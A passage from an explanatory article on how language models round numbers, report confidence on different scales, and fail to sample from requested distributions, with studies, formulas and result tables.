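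The limit depends heavily on the kind of instruction. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, found that GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 simple word-replacement rules and still make 95 percent of the replacements correctly. A request for a number may need only a range, a precision and a rule for choosing, so it is unlikely to overload the model unless it is part of a much longer prompt.

Adding one line to a prompt can sometimes reduce a bias when longer reasoning doesn't. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models for anchoring, the tendency of a number in the prompt to pull the model's answer toward it. Telling the models to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring slightly on all five test questions, though the result just missed statistical significance. Longer reasoning made no difference. Even a small reduction is a reason not to dismiss prompt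 changes just because they can't remove a bias completely.

### When a developer can test the prompt

A developer with one repeated task only needs a prompt that works for that task, and can test for this directly. Suppose a company wants a model to mark thousands of essays out of 100. Its developer can collect 200 essays that teachers have already marked, run the prompt on them, and calculate both the rounding index and the average error. The developer can then add an instruction about precision, run the test again, and keep the change only if the marks get closer to the teachers'. The test has to include the error because a model could lower its rounding index just by replacing every 70 with 71.

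The best argument for more specific prompts is that the developer measures what each change does, so it doesn't matter that limits do more than filter answers or that models sometimes ignore bans. Yang and colleagues found that such testing can help. They started with prompts containing 19 requirements and used two automatic methods to improve them, guided by separate checks on each requirement. Accuracy rose by 4.8 percent on average. One of the methods only chose which requirements to state, and it shortened the prompts by more than 40 percent.

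The result holds only for the task and model that the developer tested, so an update means testing again. Someone asking a single question can't do any of this. The more basic limitation is that developers can test only for biases they have thought of. Yang and colleagues calculated how many outputs a developer must inspect to have a 95 percent chance of spotting an unstated requirement that the model sometimes breaks:

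N = log(1 − 0.95)/log(1 − r × v × d)

Here r is the share of cases in which the requirement matters, v is how often the model breaks it in those cases, and d is the chance that the developer notices a violation. If a requirement matters in 20 percent of cases, the model breaks it in half of those cases, and the developer always notices, N is about 29. If the developer notices one violation in ten, N rises to about 300.

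Numerical biases are especially hard to notice because each answer can look reasonable by itself. A mark of 75 doesn't look wrong until someone sees how many other essays received 75. A developer who checks for rounding may still miss a tendency to favour whichever option the prompt mentions first, as GPT-4o-mini did with some pairs of colours. If the developer has no reason to look for a bias and no single answer reveals it, d is zero, and the developer won't find the bias however many answers they read.

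## Does telling a model how to report a number stop it rounding?

The models Ross and Lo tested rounded less when the prompt required a web search, but that prompt included nothing about round numbers. A more obvious remedy is to tell the model not to round, which Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested as one of 38 forecasting prompts in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*.

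### Asking for forecasts that aren't round

The researchers gave four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of 2024. The answers became known in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised them. The control prompt asked for a probability between 0 and 100 percent. One of the 37 variations told the model to make sure its predictions "do not unnecessarily favour round numbers".

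The study measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast as a fraction, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of forecasts. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25. The four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227.

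With the instruction about round numbers, the score was 0.011 worse than with the control prompt. An instruction with no effect would produce a gap that large about 4 percent of the time, so one or two such results are likely among 37 prompts. After a standard correction for the number of prompts, the p-value is 0.253, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. (The results table also lists an adjusted value of 0.774, which appears to apply the correction twice.) A simpler analysis put the difference at 0.007, also well within chance. The results show no sign that the instruction improved the forecasts and no firm evidence that it harmed them. Only two of the 37 prompts did significant harm, and one of those asked for several candidate forecasts.

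Accuracy is a poor way to detect a change in rounding, though. If an event has a 72 percent chance of happening, forecasting 70 instead of 72 worsens the expected Brier score by 0.02², or 0.0004. Rounding to the nearest five worsens it by about 0.0002 on average across all final digits. The measured difference had a standard error of about 0.005, some 25 times as large, so the instruction could have ended rounding completely without producing a visible gain in accuracy.

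By the same arithmetic, random changes would have to move the forecasts by about ten points to worsen the score by 0.011, so changes to the final digits are unlikely to have caused the difference. The average forecast rose from 45.3 to 47.9 percent, so the instruction may have changed what the models predicted as well as how they expressed it. The difference in accuracy could still be due to chance.

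Schoenegger and colleagues don't report how many forecasts stayed round, so we can't tell from their results whether the models followed the instruction. All four models also date from 2024. A second study added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini but didn't include this instruction.

More recent forecasting prompts routinely include a request for precision. The prompt in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, includes the line "Be granular—distinguish 0.6 from 0.7". In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same wording for a model they train to search for news and make forecasts. Both numbers are multiples of 10%, so a model could follow the advice and still round every forecast to the nearest 10%. The line is part of a longer prompt, and its own effect on rounding is unknown.

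### What models do with a scale from 0 to 100

A prompt can also change the scale without mentioning rounding. Dai and Wang tested this with verbalised confidence, the number a model gives for how sure it is of an answer. Six models answered 3,136 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and rated their confidence in each answer with a whole number. The prompts used thirteen scales, always defining the bottom as no confidence and the top as absolute certainty, so only the numbers on the scale changed.

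The table shows what the models did with the usual scale of 0 to 100. The last column is how often a model was right when it gave its most common number.

| Model | Most common number | Share of answers | Share of top three numbers | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 83% |
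| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 71% |

Three numbers make up 78 to 92 percent of each model's answers, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers. But overconfidence is a bigger problem than rounding. When GPT-5.2 answered 95, it was right 85 percent of the time, and rounding to the nearest five can explain only about two points of that ten-point gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported absolute certainty in over two-thirds of its answers and was wrong in about a fifth of those.

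### Measuring whether the confidence is useful

If a new scale makes the numbers less round, users also need to know whether the numbers are still informative. Dai and Wang tested this with meta-d′, a statistic from psychology that measures how well someone's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

To calculate it, they picked a cut-off near the top of the scale and called everything above it high confidence. They then compared the share of right answers with high confidence, H, with the share of wrong answers with high confidence, F:

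meta-d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, where 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. If a model is highly confident in 84 percent of its right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones, its meta-d′ is about 1. If the two shares are equal, meta-d′ is 0 and the model's confidence doesn't help identify its errors.

Easy questions can inflate this figure, so they divided it by d′, which measures how well the model could separate right from wrong in the task itself. A ratio of 1 means the stated confidence captures all of that ability. On the 0-to-100 scale, the ratio ranged from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2.

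The ratio is better for comparing scales than for judging how well a model's stated confidence separates its correct answers from its errors. Psychologists normally calculate d′ from people's answers alone, but Dai and Wang's formula also uses the stated confidence, with a different cut-off.

### Irregular ranges reduce rounding at a cost

Some of the scales had deliberately awkward limits, such as 0 to 73. A model that adjusts to the scale should spread its confidence scores over the new range, while one biased toward certain numbers should keep writing 50 and 70. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2. The chance level for the rounding index is 21 in 101 on the 0 to 100 scale and 7 in 36 on the 3 to 38 scale.

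| Range | Multiples of five | Rounding index | Out of range | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 94.2% | 0.93 | 0.0% | 0.92 |
| 0 to 97 | 89.1% | 0.86 | 0.5% | 0.90 |
| 0 to 73 | 76.8% | 0.71 | 1.8% | 0.85 |
| 7 to 79 | 74.5% | 0.68 | 2.1% | 0.85 |
| 14 to 86 | 72.1% | 0.65 | 2.4% | 0.84 |
| 3 to 38 | 58.3% | 0.48 | 8.6% | 0.72 |

Changing the scale to run from 3 to 38 made the model round less often, cutting the index to about half its value on the standard scale. But multiples of five were still three times as common as expected by chance, and the confidence it reported became much less useful. The other five models followed the same pattern. On this scale, 59 to 68 percent of their answers were multiples of five, and up to 21 percent were out of range.

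The figures for 3 to 38 probably understate the rounding, because Dai and Wang counted multiples of five only inside the range. A model that answered 40 would have rounded without adding to the rounding figure. They treated an answer as out of range only if it missed the range by more than 5 percent of the scale's width, which is 1.75 points here, so 40 would be out of range but 39 would not. If all of GPT-5.2's out-of-range answers were multiples of five, its share would be about 67 percent and its index 0.59.

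Usefulness suffers because the models seem to treat 90 as a confident answer wherever the scale begins, although the prompt told them what both ends meant. On a scale from 20 to 100, which raised only the bottom, the models did about as well as before. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence at all, GPT-5.2's ratio fell to 0.69 and Qwen3-30B's to 0.43. The models mostly kept answering near 100 instead of spreading their answers over the smaller range. The middle 90 percent of Qwen3-30B's answers covered 3.1 percent of the scale, or a little over one point.

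### Why a scale from 0 to 20 worked best

Of the five scales that started at 0 and ended at a familiar number, 0 to 20 gave the most useful confidence scores. Dai and Wang tested these scales on a seventh model as well. The average ratio was 0.70 for 0 to 5, 0.77 for 0 to 10, 0.82 for 0 to 20, 0.77 for 0 to 50 and 0.76 for 0 to 100. All seven models did significantly better on 0 to 20 than on 0 to 100, though the gain was small for the best of them, GPT-5.2, whose ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95.

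The scale from 0 to 20 has 21 steps, one for each multiple of five from 0 to 100 percent. An answer of 19 out of 20, for example, is the same as 95 percent. A model that can only answer in multiples of five can therefore give all the same answers on this scale. Like a request for answers to the nearest 5, the scale builds the rounding in instead of removing it. A scale from 0 to 5 is too coarse to match those answers, because it has no step between 80 and 100 percent.

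This explains why the shorter scale does no harm, but not why it helps. If a model only divided its old numbers by five, its right and wrong answers would be just as easy to tell apart as before. GPT-5.2 must have done something else, and the numbers it gave for the general-knowledge questions were more varied on the shorter scale. Their entropy rose from 1.48 to 2.85 bits, which is like going from an even choice among about three numbers to one among about seven.

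The model also started rounding on the new scale. On the same questions, 61.3 percent of its answers were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20, compared with the 5 in 21 (23.8 percent) expected by chance. The index is 0.49, almost the same as for 3 to 38, but the new scale avoided the out-of-range answers and the loss of usefulness. A user who converts the answers to percentages will see many multiples of 25. Counting multiples of five after the conversion would be misleading, because every point on the scale converts to a multiple of five.

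GPT-5.2's ratio was still 0.03 higher on the 0-to-20 scale at a temperature of 1, where the model doesn't always give its most probable answer. The higher temperature slightly reduced rounding on the 0-to-100 scale, where multiples of five fell from 94.2 to 88.1 percent of answers, but it also lowered the ratio on the general-knowledge questions from 0.94 to 0.91. The 0-to-20 scale's advantage was the same size when the prompt asked the model to act as a careful forecaster.

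### An even shorter scale

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compares a 101-step confidence scale, 0 to 100, with a ten-step scale, 0 to 9. Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sorted film reviews, shopping searches and questions into categories and stated their confidence each time.

On the 101-number scale, the five most common numbers made up 92 percent of Qwen3-32B's answers and 96 percent of Claude's. On the ten-number scale, they made up 99 percent of each model's answers. Some of this increase was inevitable, because if answers were spread evenly, any five numbers would account for 50 percent of them on the shorter scale but only about 5 percent on the longer one.

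To measure how useful the confidence scores were, the researchers removed the least confident answers step by step and averaged the accuracy of the rest. Qwen3-32B scored 0.713 on the longer scale and 0.716 on the shorter, and Claude scored 0.771 and 0.773. The shorter scale neither fixed the clustering nor made the confidence scores noticeably less useful. Dai and Wang's averages were also almost identical for 0 to 10 and 0 to 100.

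Clustering still causes a practical problem that such averages can fail to show. On one set of 872 film reviews, Qwen3-32B gave only eight different confidence numbers, and more than half of them were exactly 95. Suppose a company wants the model to handle the reviews it is fairly sure about and send the rest to a person. If it sends 23.6 percent to a person, the model is 97.9 percent accurate on the remainder. If the company needs 98 percent, the next available cut-off sends 39.7 percent to a person, because the model gave no confidence number in between.

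Merdjanovska and colleagues got round this by reading the probabilities behind the digits instead of asking for a different number. For a two-digit answer, they calculated

confidence = Σ 10d × P(first digit is d) + Σ d × P(second digit is d)

with d running from 0 to 9 in both sums. Suppose a model writes 95, having given the first digit an 80 percent chance of being 9 and a 20 percent chance of being 8. The first sum is 88. If the second digit had a 90 percent chance of being 5 and a 10 percent chance of being 0, the second sum is 4.5, and the confidence becomes 92.5. The calculation is approximate, because the probabilities for the second digit apply only after the first digit that the model actually wrote.

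With this method, the share of the five most common values fell from 92 to 1 percent, and the usefulness score rose from 0.713 to 0.736. The company in the example could reach 98 percent accuracy on the film reviews by passing on 28.1 percent of them. The model would still write 95 if asked, but the method recovers information that the written number leaves out. It works only when the provider reveals token probabilities, which the service the researchers used for Claude did not do.

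### Explaining what a mark means

A range sets which numbers a model may use, but not when to use each one. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether more explanation helps when a model marks answers. They had GPT-5-mini mark 2,284 of its own answers on thirteen scales, then converted all the marks to a scale of 0 to 100.

On a scale from 0 to 5, the model gave the top mark 78.9 percent of the time. In a further test with a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58.5 percent of cases. When the marks are converted to marks out of 100, 5 out of 5 becomes 100 but 7.0 becomes 80, so an answer could lose 20 points because the model chose the whole number. On a scale from 3.7 to 4.7, however, the most common mark was 4.6, so a preference for whole numbers doesn't fully explain the results.

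Kim and colleagues then tried two additions to the prompt. One was a list of every allowed mark (6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2). The other was an instruction to give the top mark to a fully correct or excellent answer. The table shows how often the converted mark differed by more than ten points from the mark on the 0-to-5 scale.

| What the model marked | Range only | Allowed marks listed | Top mark explained |
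|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| Competition maths | 63.3% | 25.8% | 14.2% |
| Expert science questions | 83.5% | 67.0% | 22.5% |
| Computer code | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| Following exact instructions | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% |
| Open-ended requests | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

The explanation helped much more than the list. A list adds little to a range, because both allow 7.0 and 7.2, whereas the explanation gives the model a reason to choose 7.2. The explanation worked best where a judge can check whether an answer is fully correct, as in mathematics. On open-ended requests, where the model has to decide what counts as excellent, most of the marks still changed with the scale.

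These percentages measure agreement with the 0-to-5 marks, not accuracy. Most of those marks were the maximum, so any instruction that encourages top marks will improve agreement, even if some answers don't deserve them.

Explaining the ends of a scale isn't always enough, either. Dai and Wang told the models in their prompts that 38 meant absolute certainty, but GPT-5.2 still gave numbers outside the range and favoured multiples of five. One possible reason is that a judge can often justify calling an answer fully correct, but a model can seldom justify absolute certainty. It needs guidance on the numbers in the middle, which neither study's prompts gave.

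Unusual scales affect more capable models less. When Kim and colleagues compared a scale from 0.74 to 1.48 with one from 0 to 5, the converted marks differed by more than ten points in 12.7 percent of cases for GPT-5.4 and 99.1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The instructions above might therefore matter less for newer models, though the researchers tested the instructions only on GPT-5-mini.

### Asking for decimals

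Asking for decimals is a simpler way to get finer numbers. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand research papers, compared whole-number marks with decimal marks on a scale from 0 to 5. Three models marked answers to 300 questions, and the researchers checked the marks against people's judgements of which answers were better.

Decimal marks agreed slightly better with the human judgements than whole-number marks did. On an average of three measures, where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5 rose from 0.844 to 0.854, Gemini 3 from 0.847 to 0.856, and Claude 4.5 from 0.837 to 0.839. The improvement was clearest when the marks were used to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, where Gemini 3 rose from 0.709 to 0.733. Whole numbers from 0 to 5 often produce ties, which decimals can break. But all three judges did very slightly worse with decimals on a measure of how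 well their marks ranked the competing systems overall.

*RPC-Bench* reports that whole-number marks clustered more, but gives no figures. It's also unclear how far the result applies to longer scales. Allowing one decimal place increased the number of possible marks from six to 51, whereas a scale from 0 to 100 already has more steps than models use. A model asked for decimals could also still round to the nearest half, writing 3.5 or 4.5.

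Models don't often state their confidence this precisely without being asked. In a pilot run, Dai and Wang left out the instruction to give a whole number, and only about 8 percent of the answers contained a decimal or a range such as "85–90". The main runs included the instruction to make the answers easier to process, so their results don't show what would happen if a prompt asked for decimals on a 0-to-100 scale.

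### Example numbers in the prompt

Prompts often include an example reply, which usually contains a number. Ye and colleagues use 0.63 and 0.37 in their forecasting prompt, which might encourage unrounded answers, but they don't compare these numbers with rounder examples.

A model shown an example answer can also keep repeating a different number. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, asked the small model Qwen2-VL-2B to identify food in photographs and state its confidence. The prompt's example included "Confidence: 85". The model answered 90 almost every time, even when very dark photographs cut its accuracy from 99 to 22 percent. It evidently wasn't copying the 85, but the example may have led it to give a high, round number. Ferdous acknowledges that the prompt may be partly responsible. A pilot with five images compared three prompts,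 but only on how often they produced a readable confidence, and the main experiment used just one prompt with this model.

Schoenegger and colleagues came closest to a comparison, though they had another purpose. One of their prompts included three sample forecasts of 65, 40 and 55 percent, all multiples of five. Its Brier score was 0.007 worse than the control's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They report the prompt's accuracy but not whether the models rounded more after seeing round examples.

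## Can a model be made to spread its choices evenly?

A prompt can tell a model to give each answer equally often or with uneven odds, such as 70 percent A and 30 percent B. Researchers test whether the model does this by sending the same prompt many times and comparing the frequency of each answer with the requested odds.

### Stating the odds

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, sent GPT-4o several such requests, 200 times each, at temperature 1. The table's last column gives the total variation distance between the replies and the requested odds.

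| Requested odds | Share of most common answer | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 100% | 0.00 |
| A 70%, B 30% | 100% | 0.30 |
| 1 and 5, 50% each; never 2, 3 or 4 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Three options: 50%, 30%, 20% | 98% | 0.48 |
| 1 to 5, all equal | 94% | 0.74 |

In the third case the model never gave 2, 3 or 4, as the prompt required, but it never gave 5 either. The instruction did have an effect, since all 200 replies changed from A to B when the researchers swapped the odds so that B had 70 percent. GPT-4o gave the more likely answer every time, as it mostly did with the coloured marbles.

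A higher temperature can't repair this. Without any odds in the prompt, A was about 665 times as likely as B. Adding "70 percent A" raised that to about 2.5 million times. Because temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T, reaching 7 to 3 would take

T = ln(2,500,000)/ln(7/3) ≈ 17

OpenAI's service allows a temperature of at most 2. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures as high as 10 on the models they tested. The answers still failed statistical tests for the requested distribution, and more of them contained no readable number as the temperature rose.

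### Describing works where sampling fails

The KAIST researchers then tried ten prompts on five tasks: an even choice from 1 to 5, a fair coin flip, the 70/30 choice and two uneven choices among five options. The table shows the average distance from the requested odds.

| Prompt | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Plain request for one answer | 0.52 |
| Adds the frequencies of the model's past answers | 0.47 |
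| Adds an apology for unclear earlier instructions | 0.48 |
| States the past frequencies as facts about "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| Names the bias and tells the model to counteract it | 0.52 |
| Adds 20 sample answers in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Adds four reasoning steps | 0.43 |
| Adds a sampling procedure to work through | 0.48 |
| Asks for a list of 20 answers | 0.03 |
| Asks for the probabilities | 0.03 |

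Naming the bias in the prompt didn't change the average distance from the target, but only because its effects cancelled out. The distance fell from 0.30 to 0.125 for the 70/30 choice and rose from 0.60 to 0.78 for one of the five-option choices.

The last prompt was an easy test because it stated the odds. The model only had to repeat them, and ordinary software then made the 200 draws. Opinion surveys are a harder test because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. For 100 questions from American surveys, the researchers had GPT-4o reply as 100 invented respondents, and the replies were an average distance of 0.46 from the real results. Asking once for the probabilities of the five possible answers reduced the distance to 0.22. When the researchers repeated some questions 50 times for the same invented respondent, 57 percent of the question-respondent pairs produced the same answer every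 time.

Newer models also describe a distribution better than they sample from it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time the researchers asked for a random number from 1 to 100. GPT-5.4 did much better, giving its most common answer, 73, in only 11 percent of replies. But on the five tasks with stated odds, its separate replies were still 0.29 from the target on average, while its lists of 20 answers matched the target exactly.

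### Why separate calls cannot balance one another

A model that answers a thousand separate requests has no record of the other 999. If it gives 17 a probability of 0.5, about 50 of 100 replies will be 17, and about 5,000 of 10,000. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, write the expected error after N separate calls as

error(N) = Δ + (a term that shrinks like 1/√N)

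where Δ is the gap between the model's own probabilities and the requested ones. More calls remove the sampling noise but leave Δ. When a model writes a list instead, each number can depend on the ones before it, so a shortage of 4s early on can lead to more 4s later.

Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked for 1,000 numbers from each of 15 distributions, among them an even spread from 0 to 1 and the bell curve. When they asked for each number in a separate call, ten models failed a statistical test on all 15 distributions, and the eleventh passed on one. When they asked for the numbers in a single list, the best model passed on six and the typical model on one. A fair generator would fail such a test about once in a hundred tries.

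The same failure appears when the random choice is part of a larger task. Zhao and colleagues told six models to write medical multiple-choice questions with the correct answer placed at random. GPT-OSS-120B put it at C in 54.6 percent of questions and at A in 4.5 percent. The models also wrote descriptions of people whose heights were supposed to average 169 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The heights varied too little, with standard deviations from 0.9 to 5.6 cm.

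An opponent who looks for a pattern can exploit uneven choices. Gu and colleagues told three Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, each with equal probability. An attacker who learns the pattern will hit the server that the model inspects least, and succeeds with probability 1 − min(p), where min(p) is that server's share of inspections. The attacker would succeed between 96.6 and 99.9 percent of the time against the three models, compared with 75 percent if all four servers were inspected equally often.

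Zhao and colleagues conclude that language models have no working internal sampler. The KAIST researchers argue instead that the model only has to supply the right probabilities, because the software that draws tokens supplies the randomness. Dice work the same way, giving an even spread without any memory of earlier throws because each face is equally likely. The KAIST explanation fits the evidence better, because base models, whose probabilities are usually much closer to even, also come much closer to an even spread in separate calls.

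### Why a balanced list may not be random

Lists do better on such tests partly because the tests count how often each number appears and ignore the order. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for 1,024 random digits, and the frequencies were sometimes about right. But in some lists the model settled into repeating the same ten digits, such as 3, 7, 1, 8, 2, 6, 5, 4, 9, 0, so anyone who had seen one cycle could predict the rest. The first digit of each list was still biased, and the lists were often the wrong length, some with more than 10,000 numbers.

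The KAIST lists have the same problem. GPT-4o's coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails, and lists from separate calls had almost the same order. The lists were also too even. Twenty flips of a fair coin give exactly ten heads only about 18 percent of the time. When the task was to choose evenly from 1 to 5, ten lists of 20 numbers matched the target exactly, whereas 200 fair draws would typically miss it by about 0.06.

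The length of the list matters because the model can only match the proportions if the list has enough numbers. When the researchers asked for a list of one number from 1 to 5, the distance from an even spread was 0.60. It fell to 0.24 with two numbers and to zero with five, which is enough to include each number once.

Gu and colleagues also tried a compromise, asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for one digit at a time while showing it all its earlier answers. The model chose each digit roughly equally often, but it tended to avoid its most recent ones. In a random series, one digit in ten repeats the digit before it.

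These lists work for a teacher who wants to divide thirty pupils evenly among five topics, but they are too predictable for a raffle.

### How far an instruction moves the spread

Entropy measures how varied a set of answers is:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

The sum runs over the possible answers, and p is the probability of each. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0, and one that chooses evenly among five answers has an entropy of ln(5), or about 1.61 nats. Raising e to the power H gives the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy. A 70/30 choice has an entropy of 0.61 nats, equivalent to about 1.8 equally likely answers.

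*Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction* tested open models on choices between two options with no correct answer. When told to be as certain or as uncertain as possible, several of the models changed their entropy in the intended direction, and more explicit prompts worked better. But the resulting choices can still be far from an even split. For example, a hypothetical model that moves from 95/5 to 80/20 raises its entropy from 0.20 to 0.50 nats but still chooses one option four times as often as the other.

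In the three Qwen3 models that Huang and Liu tested, asking for every number to be equally likely moved about two-thirds of the probability (a total variation distance of 0.65 to 0.71). The result may still have been uneven, because moving two-thirds of the probability from 17 to 23 would give the same distance.

### Varying the prompt instead

The KAIST researchers got more variety from separate calls by varying the wording. They asked four small open models five open-ended survey questions, such as one about the respondent's occupation, 200 times each. In one condition the wording was fixed. In another, software picked one of six versions that differed only in spaces and punctuation, and in a third, one of ten paraphrases.

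Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the occupation question had an entropy of 0.73 nats with fixed wording, 0.88 with changed spaces and punctuation, and 1.91 with paraphrases. Going from fixed wording to paraphrases was therefore like going from about two equally likely occupations to about seven. Across all twenty combinations of model and question, paraphrasing added 0.98 nats on average, and changing spaces and punctuation added 0.01. Paraphrasing helped most where the fixed wording gave the least variety, and it reduced entropy in the two cases that were already the most varied.

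The extra variety may come from the random choice of paraphrase rather than from the model. If each of the ten paraphrases always produced one answer, different from the others, picking a paraphrase at random would give an entropy of ln(10), or 2.30 nats, even though no individual prompt gave any variety. The gain of 1.18 nats on occupations is well within what the random choice could add by itself.

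Some of the variety does reflect real differences in opinion, though. In the opinion surveys, changing the wording and the order of the options brought GPT-4o's simulated answers closer to the real ones, cutting the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also matched the real ones better. Still, asking for the probabilities directly gave a smaller distance, 0.22. The researchers didn't test paraphrasing on requests for a number, and nothing in the method would spread ten different favourites evenly over thirty numbers.

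### Asking for candidates with probabilities

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed Verbalized Sampling, which involves asking a model for several answers instead of one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, and then drawing one according to those probabilities. The idea is that human raters prefer familiar text, so tuning on their ratings makes a model's single replies less varied, and asking for several answers restores some of the variety.

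The KAIST researchers asked GPT-4o for probabilities, which is essentially the same method as Verbalized Sampling. On the survey questions, the two gave almost identical distances, 0.22 for the KAIST prompt and 0.23 for Verbalized Sampling.

The method gives an even choice of number only if the model lists every option. Five candidates leave out 25 of the numbers from 1 to 30, so even a fair draw from one such list is 25/30, or 0.83, from an even spread. If the prompt asks for all thirty with equal probabilities, the model only has to write 1/30 thirty times, and the software that makes the draw supplies all the randomness. If the model picks from its own list instead, its usual preference can return.

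The probabilities may not be what makes the method useful. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with asking for all the answers in a list. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain list covered 92.8 percent of the possible answers and the version with probabilities covered 87.2 percent. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 93.8 percent, respectively.

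### Training can widen or narrow the gap

The KAIST researchers also traced the problem through OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from every stage of tuning. On the five tasks with stated odds, the base model's answers averaged 0.236 from the target. The distance rose to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference optimisation and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Extra training on code didn't have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on a large amount of additional code scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.540.

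In those comparisons, the base models saw example answers and the tuned models did not, the same difference that complicated Ansari's results. A further experiment removed this difference by using one prompt throughout. The researchers took the change that tuning had made to a model's internal values and added different amounts of it to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose steadily from 0.198 with none of the change to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 with 125 percent.

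Training can also bring a model's choices closer to a target distribution. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*, a post on an online forum, describes fine-tuning models on the distributions they should follow. Their answers improved even for kinds of distribution left out of the training. Some of the models already gave valid answers nearly every time before the training, so better formatting can't explain their gain.

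### Random numbers from a tool

Computers usually get random numbers from a pseudo-random number generator, a fixed calculation whose results look random. The calculation starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same results.

Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code that called a random number generator. The answers were still badly uneven, because each call ran in a fresh environment that seemed to start from the same seed. They then told the models to set the seed from the current time. Gemini 3.0 Pro did so reliably and its digits were evenly spread, but the Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left out the line that set the seed. Calls made at almost the same moment could still produce biased results.

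### Working through a generator by hand

Strong models can also carry out the calculation in writing, without running any code. Gu and colleagues put a simple generator in the prompt, along with a seed. It computes

new value = (a × seed + c) mod m

where "mod m" means the remainder after dividing by m. Their constants were large (a was 1,103,515,245), but small ones show how it works. Let a be 5, c be 3, m be 16 and the seed be 7. Then 5 × 7 + 3 is 38, and dividing 38 by 16 leaves a remainder of 6. To turn 6 into a choice from 1 to 4, divide it by 4, which leaves 2, and add 1. The answer is 3.

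With the full-sized constants and digits from 0 to 9, Qwen3-8B got the right result 97.5 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3 percent. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B was right only 21.3 percent of the time.

The answers are only as unpredictable as the seeds. In the small example, seeds of 7, 8, 9 and 10 give 3, 4, 1 and 2, so four consecutive seeds produce every choice exactly once. The full-sized generator also follows a pattern. Because a and c are odd and m is even, an even seed always gives an odd digit and an odd seed always gives an even one. Gu and colleagues suggest numbering the calls and using each call's number plus a constant as its seed, which would make odd and even digits alternate. For Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, their test of how evenly the digits were spread gave a p-value of 1.00, meaning that fair draws would almost never be spread so evenly. This suits a balanced sample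 but not a raffle, which needs seeds that nobody can guess.

### A procedure needs a random input

A simpler method is to put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and ask the model to convert it. To choose a number from 1 to 30, the model can multiply the random number by 30, drop the fraction and add 1. If the random number is 0.639, the product is 19.17 and the answer is 20, which tuned models almost never choose on their own. Gu and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more converted such numbers into evenly spread digits.

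The KAIST researchers had GPT-4o follow nearly the same procedure, except that the model had to make up the number between 0 and 1 itself. For the 70/30 choice, it was supposed to answer A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise, and it did so in all 200 replies. But every number it made up was between 0.23 and 0.65, so every answer was A. On two of the five tasks, the final answer usually didn't match the number.

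Telling a model to "choose randomly" gives it no way to do so, and a written procedure is no better if its first step is to think of a random number. Gu and colleagues found that models favoured certain seeds when they had to choose their own. A procedure works when the randomness comes from outside the model and the remaining steps are easy enough for the model to carry out. Drawing from a bell curve with the written generator, for example, takes two rounds of calculation. The second requires multiplying two very large numbers, which Gemini 2.5 Pro did correctly less than 5 percent of the time.

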